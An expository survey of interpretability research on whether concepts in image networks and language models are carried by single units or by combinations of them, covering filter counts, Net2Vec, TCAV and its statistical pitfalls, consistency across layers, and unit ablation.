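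The results are also limited by which concepts Broden includes. Bau and colleagues noted that a unit will score badly if it detects a concept missing from Broden, however clear the concept is to a person. The same applies to rotated directions. The matching experiments make it less likely that the units' advantage comes only from the choice of labels, but we still can't tell how many unlisted concepts the rotation destroyed or revealed. IoU scores, like top images, also can't show whether the network uses a direction.

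Given these limits, the findings of 2013 and 2017 conflict less than they first appear to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors found that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than units, and described their experience as broadly consistent with both findings. Many random directions have top images that share a theme, but far fewer meet Bau and colleagues' requirement of matching a named concept across thousands of images.

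Olah and his co-authors also gave an example of a useful direction that combined two units. When they added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic", the image constructed for the resulting direction was a black-and-white mosaic. They had chosen the two units by hand, however, and said of the general problem that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

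## Counting the filters a class needs

The rotation test doesn't show whether a single unit is enough to represent a concept. Agrawal and colleagues had tested this more directly in 2014, three years earlier. They measured how well each conv5 filter recognises a class by itself, and then how many filters a classifier needs to do almost as well as it does with all 256. For most classes this took dozens of filters, though the procedure can't rule out that a smaller set would be enough.

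### One filter for a whole class

Top images can't identify a grandmother-cell filter, which has to respond to every member of its class and to nothing else. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave each filter an average precision for each class, calculated as follows:

1. Rank all the images by the filter's activation, highest first.
2. At each member of the class, note what fraction of the images down to that point belong to the class.
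3. Average these fractions over all members of the class.

If a collection has three cats and they rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the fractions are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the average precision is 0.77. A filter scores 1 only if it ranks every cat above everything else.

The images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has labelled boxes around objects of 20 classes. Using only the contents of the boxes kept most of the background out. For most classes, even the best filters became imprecise well before they had detected most of the objects in the class. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a filter that resembled a grandmother cell.

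Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied stricter standards to AlexNet and found no grandmother cells, meaning that no unit responded more strongly to every image of one class than to all other images. They recorded about 5,200 units in conv5 and the two fully connected layers after it, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The closest was a unit for Monarch butterflies, but at least one image from another class activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

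How selective another Monarch unit appears depends heavily on the measure. Of the unit's 60 top images, 59 were Monarchs, so it easily passed the 75% criterion that Bolei Zhou and colleagues had used in 2015 to identify "object detectors". But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the level that best separated Monarchs from other images, nearly all the images above it showed something else.

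That last result is less bad than it sounds, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. A unit that responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other images would still be wrong about 85% of the time it responded. ImageNet's classes are also narrow. It divides cats into several breeds, so a perfect cat filter would fail this test because it would respond to all of them. This may partly explain the disagreement with the 2014 result, which used the single class "cat".

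Gale and colleagues also checked units in two other networks that Network Dissection, the IoU method used in the rotation test, had labelled as bus detectors. Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. No unit had more than 58 buses in its top 100 images, and some had none. Yet one unit with 53 buses in its top 100 responded about ten times as strongly to buses as to other images on average. That unit clearly carries information about buses, but a network that relied on it alone would make many mistakes. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that whether to call it a detector is partly a question of terminology.

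### Adding filters until the classifier is nearly complete

If one filter isn't enough, a combination might be. Agrawal and colleagues counted how many filters each class needed:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the class from the other 19, using all 256 conv5 activations. The classifier learns a weight for each filter and computes the weighted sum w · φ(x).
2. Rank the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
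3. Keep only the top k filters and train a new classifier on them. Repeat this for 17 values of k, from 1 to 256.
4. Find the smallest k that reaches a given share of the full classifier's average precision.

The list of weights w is a direction in activation space, so this amounts to asking how many units a useful direction for the class has to include. These are the counts for half of the classes, in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet:

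| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| TV monitor | 2 | 25 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Chair | 5 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarised the 90% counts as around 30 to 40 filters for most classes. This is a little low, since eight of the 20 classes fall in that range and nine need more. The larger counts are also rough, because the researchers tried no values between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100.

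The count of one for "person" is less impressive than it seems, because people make up more than a third of the labelled objects in PASCAL. A filter that ranked images at random would have an average precision equal to that share, which is at least a third of full performance.

The counts also depend on what the network was trained to do. In fc7, the last layer before the output, reaching 90% of full performance took between 8 and 40 of the 4,096 units. After further training on PASCAL's own classes, a single fc7 unit was enough for half of full performance in 18 of the 20 classes, and two units were enough for 90% on cars and people. The same training changed the conv5 counts much less. Training can apparently produce nearly local codes for the target classes in a layer close to the output without doing so in an earlier layer.

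### Correlated filters

The size of a filter's weight is an unreliable guide to its importance when filters resemble each other. A standard linear classifier penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten conv5 filters respond identically to cows, and their weights must add up to 1. The penalty is 1² = 1 if one filter has all the weight, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if each filter has a weight of 0.1, so the classifier spreads the weight. A less informative filter with a weight of 0.2 then ranks above all ten. If 20 such filters rank first, the procedure has to select 21 filters to include a signal that any one of the ten could have supplied.

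Filters that detect the same thing can also inflate the count by filling the top of the list. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, searched for sets of filters that detect parts of objects, such as a cow's head or a car's wheel. They pooled the detections of the filters in each set and chose the sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates. In conv5, the best single filter for each part had a mean average precision of 19.0%, and the best sets, with about 19 filters each, reached 24.2%. Sets of the same size containing the individually best filters reached only 18.8%, because those filters often detected the same aspect of the part.

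Agrawal and colleagues ranked filters by their weights in a joint classifier, which partly accounts for overlap, so their lists may contain fewer duplicates. Their counts are still upper bounds. For cows, 100 filters are enough to reach 90%, but a better-chosen 20 might also be enough. Their finding that most classes have no grandmother-cell filter is more secure, because they tested it by scoring all 256 filters individually.

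### Classes with many parts

Even the true minimum might not show that a concept is spread over units. If a cow's head, legs and torso each had its own perfect filter, a classifier for cows would still need several filters, since photographs often hide some of the parts. The count would then measure how varied cows are. This is composition, which researchers distinguish from superposition, and a count of filters can't separate the two.

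One way to test this explanation is to look for filters that detect the parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this using labels for 105 parts of 16 PASCAL classes. They made detection much easier by showing the network only the box around each object, testing it on images it had been trained on, and training a correction that moved and resized each filter's detections to fit the part. The best single conv5 filters had an average precision of 19.0% with the correction and 6.1% without it.

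A part counted as having emerged if the best set of conv5 filters detected it with an average precision above 30%. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. Under a looser standard, which required only that the filters detect more than half of a part's examples, 71 passed. For many parts, then, the filters responded to most examples but also to many other things.

The results varied between parts. For a person's head, one filter reached 58.2% and no combination did better. For a cow's head, the best single filter reached 24.6%, while a set of 34 reached 41.7%. Being made of several parts can explain why some classes need many filters, but the code in conv5 still isn't local when classes are divided into parts. Some smaller divisions, such as a cow's head seen from the front or from the side, might have their own filters.

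Pooling detections is also a weaker way to combine filters than a weighted sum. It can add examples that one filter missed, but it can't use one filter to cancel another's false detections. Some parts that failed this test may therefore still have a direction that detects them well. Net2Vec later examined this possibility by learning weighted sums and counting the filters they needed.

### Whether classes share filters

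Agrawal and colleagues tested whether different classes use the same filters by taking the 50 highest-ranked conv5 filters for each class and measuring the fraction each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 of the 256 filters would share 50/256, or 0.195, on average. The researchers found little overlap, although related classes were more likely to share filters, and concluded that this "further indicates" a distributed code.

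That inference is hard to follow. A distributed code in the 1986 sense involves shared units, so finding that classes share few filters would be evidence against one. That finding fits better with a code in which each class has its own group of filters. Under Agrawal and colleagues' narrower definition, the amount of sharing doesn't affect whether a code is distributed.

The average overlap in this test also can't fall far below chance. Twenty classes with 50 filters each fill 1,000 places, and the layer has only 256 filters, so the average filter must appear on about four lists. Even if the lists shared as few filters as possible, the average overlap would be about 0.15, compared with the 0.195 expected by chance. The test can therefore rule out heavy sharing, in which most classes depend on the same 50 filters, but it can't distinguish specialised filters from a random assignment. A test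 with 12 filters per class could have done so, because 20 separate groups of 12 would fit in the layer.

A filter shared by two classes also may not represent both. The ranking ignores the sign of the weights, so a filter that detects dogs could rank high for cats only because its activation is evidence against cats.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used much smaller groups. They set each conv5 filter to zero and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell. About nine filters per class passed their cut-off, and 105 different filters passed it for at least one of the 16 classes. They too described this as little sharing. But if nine filters were drawn at random for each class, we would expect about 112 different ones, so the classes shared filters roughly as often as they would by chance.

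Some filters shared between classes make sense to people, such as those that respond to wheels on both cars and bicycles. Another filter responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It might detect a shape these parts share, or it might have several unrelated meanings.

### The same count in language models

Researchers have since applied this kind of count to language models, where they usually call units neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

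They also tested whether the ranking method distorts the result. For small k, one of their methods searches for the best possible set of neurons instead of relying on a ranking, although they gave it a one-minute limit and only 50 preselected neurons to choose from. They compared it with simply picking the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

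| Way of choosing neurons | k = 1 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 |

The simple ranking did almost as well as the search, so a poor ranking is probably not a major source of error here. This may not hold for the 2014 counts, which used a different ranking on a different kind of network. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which repeated the method with correlated concepts, found that ranking by a classifier's weights worked better for small sets of neurons, but ranking by the difference in averages generally became better somewhere between five and ten neurons.

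Individual cases differ widely from the averages. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that responded almost only to French text or to code in the programming language Go. Recognising the phrase "social security" took three neurons. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" from nearly everything else. When they probed for false statements, performance kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that the large probe was detecting something like how unexpected a statement's ending was, so a high count can also mean that the layer does not encode the concept.

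They added a control that the 2014 study lacked, comparing the best neurons for recognising compound words with the best directions in a random basis. The neurons were more predictive, which agrees with the rotation test in AlexNet. They also noted that if separate neurons handle different kinds of athlete, only one should fire for any given athlete. Checking whether only one fires identifies a concept that is a union of narrower ones, but it fails for a concept that requires several properties at once, such as "living female soccer player".

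Later counts range from a handful of neurons to several dozen. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), between 45 and 62 of 9,216 neurons were enough to identify AI-written text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, depending on which model had written it. Probes using all the neurons reached 90.5% to 98.8%.

When a probe selects only a few neurons, others might have worked too. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is false. The probes were trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. With the ten identical cow filters, this penalty is the same whether one filter gets all the weight or the ten share it, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Across three sets of questions, the probes kept 22 of the model's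 348,160 neurons in total. Nineteen of the 22 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed among the top-ranked ones.

A successful one-neuron probe does not mean that the neuron represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a larger set of learned directions. Neurons did as well or better on a standard set of probing tasks in all eight comparisons. Within that set, transcoders did better only on tasks about specific two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more such tasks. The selected neurons ranked a text containing the phrase above one without it 98.8% of the time on average. But the text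 that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase, while the text that activated each transcoder direction most contained it in 75.6% of cases.

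## Learning a concept as a weighted sum of filters

Agrawal and colleagues counted filters for 20 kinds of object. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) covered 1,189 concepts from Broden, the set of labelled images used in the rotation test. For each concept, it compared the best single filter in a layer with a learned weighted sum of all the layer's filters. The weighted sum usually did better, often several times better. This is the broadest evidence from the period that concepts need several units, although part of the gain comes from how the test treats single filters.

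### One weight per filter

The main version of Net2Vec marks the pixels where a concept appears. This is possible for the 682 concepts that Broden labels pixel by pixel. It works like this:

1. For each filter, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, as Network Dissection does.
2. At each position in the filter's map, write 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
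3. Give each filter one weight. At each position, add up the weights of the filters that show a 1.
4. Pass the sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and mark the position if the result is above 0.5.

In symbols, the mask for image x is

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

where Aₖ(x) is filter k's activation map, Tₖ is its threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid σ is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so a position belongs to the mask if the positive weights of its active filters outweigh the negative ones. If only one filter has a non-zero weight, and that weight is positive, the result is the filter's own mask.

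Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured intersection over union (IoU) on another. They also chose the best single filter using the first set, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

A second version of the method decides whether an image contains the concept, so it also works for scenes and textures, which Broden labels only for whole images. It averages each filter's activations over the map, takes a weighted sum of the averages, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid. Half of the test images contained the concept, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

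Only this classification version learns a direction in the usual sense. The segmentation version records only whether each activation exceeds its threshold, so its weights describe a direction in a space of zeros and ones.

### What the combination gains

These are the shares of concepts for which the learned weights matched or beat the best single filter, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
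|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The learned weights did worse than a single filter for the other 24.3% of concepts at conv5, but this doesn't show that those concepts have filters of their own. The best possible weights can't do worse than a single filter, because they could always copy it, so something must have gone wrong in learning the weights. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the failures in segmentation involved concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, or objects that cover less than 1% of the image on average. In classification at conv5, 103 of the 133 failures involved concepts shown in at most 20 training images. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023), which builds on the method, adds that the method's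 training objective isn't convex, so training can settle on weights that are not the best available.

A weighted sum has 256 adjustable weights, so it isn't surprising that it usually beats a single filter. The size of the gain is more informative. In the networks trained on labelled images, the learned weights segmented concepts 2 to 4 times as well as the best filter. In self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example from the sounds in a video or the motion of a camera, they did 5 to 6 times as well. Fong and Vedaldi took this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. They tested only trained networks, so we can't tell how much a weighted sum would improve on the best filter in a network with random weights.

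The fixed threshold also caps a single filter's IoU on common concepts. For a colour that appears in every image and covers 10% of the pixels, the cap is 0.05. If twenty filters each detected only that colour, but in different patches, their combination could cover all of it and score 20 times as high as any one of them. This may partly explain why combinations did up to 4 times better than single filters even on colours. The threshold can't account for the whole result, because the learned weights usually did better in the classification version too, which doesn't use the threshold.

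To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi repeated Agrawal and colleagues' counting procedure on conv5. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes came close to their best with about 15 filters, and most categories levelled off by 50. The earlier caution about correlated filters also applies to these counts. Segmentation of parts and materials got worse beyond 8 filters, even though training could have set the extra filters' weights to zero. This again suggests a problem in training, and better training might have moved the peak to a higher number of filters.

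### Beyond the top images

Scores for individual images show more clearly what a single filter misses. For many images of dogs, the best "dog" filter had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. These failures would not appear in a row of the filter's top images, which includes only the images that activate it most strongly.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore proposed showing examples from the whole range. They sorted the images with a non-zero IoU by score and automatically picked one at each decile. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from the learned weights were informative on most of these images, including the one at the lowest decile. The masks from the best filter were interpretable only at higher deciles. This selection favours the single filters, because it leaves out the images on which they scored zero.

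The results of single-filter tests partly carry over to the combinations. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi checked whether filters with a high IoU on their own also received large positive weights, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts at conv1 and 82% at conv5. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for significance, so these correlations may be weak. But they suggest that Network Dissection usually finds a filter that does help encode the concept, along with other filters.

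### Whether filters serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also recorded which filter was best for each concept. About 15% of the conv1 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification.

These high counts are partly expected, because conv1 has few filters and every concept has a best filter, however poor. The average conv1 filter has to be the best for 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification, so a filter that is best for 20 concepts in segmentation or 30 in classification has less than twice the average. A first-layer filter also probably doesn't represent any of the objects that it segments less badly than other filters do.

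Many filters in most layers were never the best for any concept. Fong and Vedaldi suggested that these filters probably don't help detect highly discriminative features, but a filter that was second best for 50 concepts would also be in this group.

One conv5 filter segmented sheep, horses and cows well. Broden lists these as three concepts, so the filter counts as shared. But the highlighted regions were all torsos of grazing animals, and if Broden had listed that as a concept, the filter would have had a single meaning. A shared filter like this one isn't necessarily polysemantic.

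### Neighbours and arithmetic

A concept's weights form a vector with one entry per filter. Fong and Vedaldi compared these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In segmentation at conv5, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81), "horse" (0.73) and "muzzle" (0.73). In classification, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "muzzle" (0.73), "paw" (0.65) and "tail" (0.52), and those of "bedroom" were "headboard" (0.90), "bed" (0.85) and "pillow" (0.84).

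The segmentation vectors tend to group similar objects, while the classification vectors group a thing with its parts or contents. The training images probably explain some of this difference. For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi used only images that contain the concept, so the "dog" weights had to separate dogs from grass and sofas but rarely from cats. Weights that mark any furry animal would do well at this. The classification weights were also trained on images without dogs, including images of cats. They did not need to separate a dog from its muzzle, because the two appear in the same photographs. The distance between two concept vectors therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

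The vectors also support some arithmetic like that of word vectors. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gives a vector whose nearest listed neighbour is "sky". Subtracting "wood" from "tree" gives one close to "plant" and "flower".

The cosines are very low, though. "Sky" has a cosine of only 0.17 with the vector its sum produced, an angle of about 80 degrees. The list leaves out "grass" and "blue", which would each have a cosine of 0.58 with the result if the three vectors in the sum were at right angles. The closest of 680 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, so the size of the match is no evidence of an analogy. The fact that "sky" ranked first among hundreds of concepts is some evidence, but Fong and Vedaldi published only four such sums and no success rate over a larger set. "Person" minus "torso" gave "foot" (0.12) and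 "hand" (0.10), which make sense, followed by "grass" and "mountain pass" (both 0.09).

### Testing whether the network uses a concept

Net2Vec measures how well a concept can be read from a layer, which leaves open whether the network uses it to name the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, addressed this with a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, for example:

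1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and record the layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a dividing line in a space with many dimensions.
3. Take the vector of length 1 that is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the striped images. This is the concept activation vector, v.
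4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a tiny step along v would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score.

Step 4 uses a directional derivative. If f(x) is the layer's activation for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network up to the class score, then

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

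The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the class score rises with each activation. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) have the dot product S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so more of the concept would raise the class score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

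Kim and colleagues applied this method to two networks trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found many expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, and some unwelcome ones, such as "female" with aprons. Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they also showed that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

Kim et al.'s (2018) best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which they could check what the networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions. Then they measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which showed how much it relied on the picture. All four networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without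 captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. Unlike the tests based on top images or IoU, this one compares the concept vector with what the network does, but it covers only a few very distinct concepts.

### Why a separating direction is weak evidence

Kim and colleagues kept every position in the activation maps separate, so for AlexNet's conv5 the activation space would have 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 dimensions. In a space that large, a linear classifier can almost always separate 50 concept images from 50 random ones perfectly, and so produce a concept vector, even if the "concept" images are themselves random. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on images it wasn't trained on.

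A random set of images also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This removed some spurious results, including high scores for "dotted" in zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet.

An extreme case shows why the scores are so high. If the gradient were the same for every zebra photograph, S would have the same sign for all of them, and any direction would score exactly 0 or 1. A single extreme score is therefore weak evidence.

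The t-test has weaknesses too. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, an average score of 0.51 is significantly different from 0.5 at the usual 5% level, though it hardly shows that the concept matters. The test may also accept a meaningless concept, because the concept images stay the same between runs and only the random images change. Suppose someone labels 50 random photographs a concept, and each run subtracts the average activation of 50 new random photographs from the average for the original 50. Any two of the resulting vectors share half of their random variation and typically have a cosine of about 0.5. Their TCAV scores can therefore fall on the same side of the 0.5 chance level in run after run. A safer control would replace the concept images with many different random sets and compare the concept's score with the spread of scores from those sets.

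Even a classifier that works well on new images shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) treat the classifier's accuracy as evidence of whether the network encodes a concept, and the directional derivatives as evidence of whether it uses the concept for its prediction.

The direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes an activation as αs + βd, where s is the concept's signal direction, α is its strength, and d is the direction of a distractor whose strength β varies independently of the concept. Suppose a layer has two units, with s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), so the concept affects only the first unit and the distractor affects both. The weights (1, −1) cancel the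 distractor and give α exactly. The second unit's weight is as large as the first's, although the concept never changes the second unit's activation.

In Net2Vec, a large weight therefore doesn't prove that a filter responds to the concept. In TCAV, a step along (1, −1) lowers the second unit, but adding the concept to an image would not. One remedy is to subtract the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images. If the distractor is equally common in both sets, the difference is in the signal direction, (1, 0).

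A concept vector can also partly represent other concepts. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on generated images of simple shapes and controlled which properties occurred together. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the striped-triangle class. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" also scored high. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so moving along one also meant moving partly along the other.

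TCAV keeps positions separate, so a vector can represent a concept in one part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors on images with stripes only on the left, and these vectors had large entries mainly for that side. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the "stripes on the left" vector had a high TCAV score, while the "stripes on the right" vector often scored no differently from random vectors.

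The choice of random images adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a concept vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling. They attribute this mainly to photographs with S close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector flips the sign of S. They recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random images each. Schnoor and colleagues would instead use all the images for one vector and replace the count of positive signs with a smooth function, so that a photograph with S near zero counts as about half.

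### When one vector is too coarse

Both methods assume that a single vector can represent a concept. If near and distant cars activated quite different filters, a vector learned from both would fit neither very well.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested this by learning a separate vector for each image. As in Net2Vec, each vector had one weight per filter, but it only had to separate the object from the background in that image. They then clustered similar vectors. They did this for 19 kinds of object in six networks, including newer designs called vision transformers.

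In two networks trained to locate objects, the vectors for "car" split into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four trained to classify whole images, only the near and middle-distance groups appeared. The vectors for "car", "truck" and "bus" overlapped, partly because the labels were inconsistent and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to articulated lorries. Across all classes, more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different class.

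Averaging the vectors within each cluster gave segmentations about as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better. Averaging all of a concept's vectors into one did worse than Net2Vec and about as well as a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 filters. This supports the idea that some concepts occupy several directions in a layer.

This is weaker evidence that the network divides cars by distance. Each vector separates an object from one background, so the vectors for two identical cars could differ because one car is in front of trees and the other is on a motorway. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this sensitivity to context useful because it lets them find images in which similar objects appear in similar settings. But it also means that the vectors may be clustering by background.

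### Concept vectors in different layers

A concept vector belongs to one layer, and researchers have recently tested whether vectors for the same concept agree from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues defined a strict form of agreement. Let f be the computation that turns an activation a in one layer into the activation of a later layer. A vector v₁ in the first layer is consistent with v₂ in the second if, for every input,

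f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

A weighted sum meets this condition, because adding v₁ always changes its output by the same amount. ReLU does not, because adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact consistency requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. A trained network is unlikely to compute such a sum.

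Exact agreement is thus practically impossible, so it is more useful to measure the size of the mismatch. For "striped" in a late layer of ResNet-50, the mismatch between ordinary concept vectors was smaller than for random vectors, but larger than for a vector optimised to agree. The vectors in the two layers therefore have something in common. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) used the same measure on another kind of concept vector and found that the mismatch peaked in the middle of the network, at layers 5 and 6, and then fell. Possibly the middle layers reorganise the details of a concept and the later ones only refine them.

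Disagreement between layers in TCAV scores matters more in practice. In one of the networks trained on simple shapes, "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers detected the concept with more than 93% accuracy at both layers. In ResNet-50, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones.

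Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistent layers are by calculating the share in which a concept's TCAV score was higher than that of random vectors. They rescaled this share so that 1 means all layers agree and 0 means an even split. The average was 0.841 for the simple shapes and 0.868 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 average is equivalent to about 93% of layers agreeing. But 14% of the combinations in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Someone who tests a single layer will therefore usually get the majority answer, but can't tell from that layer alone whether they have.

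The size of the effect varies more than its sign. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) computed scores for zebras at many layers of three networks. In GoogLeNet, "striped" averaged 0.78 across layers (standard deviation 0.19) and "dotted" averaged 0.46 (standard deviation 0.22). At one layer, every concept tested scored high. In ResNet50V2, the scores varied much less, but "striped" averaged only 0.59.

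He and colleagues then trained a system to merge the vectors from all layers into one and translate it back for each layer. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, this cut the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.02. However, they trained the system to reduce the variation between layers, so the drop doesn't show that the merged vector is closer to what the network does. If a concept really affects the prediction more at some layers than at others, the merged vector would hide the difference.

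## Removing single units and measuring the damage

TCAV measures how a class score responds to a tiny step along a concept vector. Ablation makes a much larger change by fixing a unit at a constant value for every photograph, then records what the network can no longer do. In 2018, one group that ablated units in image networks found that units that strongly favour a single class matter no more than other units, while another found that removing one unit could lower accuracy on a class by 23 percentage points. Both results can be true, mainly because the first group averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large loss in one class.

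### Clamping units and adding noise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested three networks: a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They removed a unit by clamping its activation to zero, or in a convolutional layer, by setting a filter's whole map to zero. In some experiments they removed one unit at a time, and in others they removed units cumulatively in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed.

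They chose zero because clamping a unit to its average value did more damage. This may be because ReLU leaves many units at zero on most images. If a unit is at 10 on 5% of images and at zero on the rest, its average is 0.5. Clamping it to zero changes its value on only 5% of images, while clamping it to 0.5 changes its value on all of them.

Ablating units tests only the directions along the axes. To test random directions, Morcos and colleagues added noise to all the units at once. They scaled the noise to how much each unit normally varies and gradually increased it.

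Morcos and colleagues removed units and added noise to compare networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training images. To force a network to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the training labels. If a photograph of a frog is labelled "truck", no general pattern leads to that label, so the network has to memorise that photograph. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner under both methods than those trained on true labels. The researchers had expected this because memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random disturbance is more likely to hit something the network relies on.

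The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. The researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The 200 networks fell into clusters instead of along a smooth line, which the researchers thought might be a side effect of how training reaches solutions.

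These curves measure how fragile a network is, not how it stores concepts. A network could break quickly because each concept depends on one unit or because each depends on every unit.

### Class selectivity

To find out whether units that favour one class matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. The score is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class.

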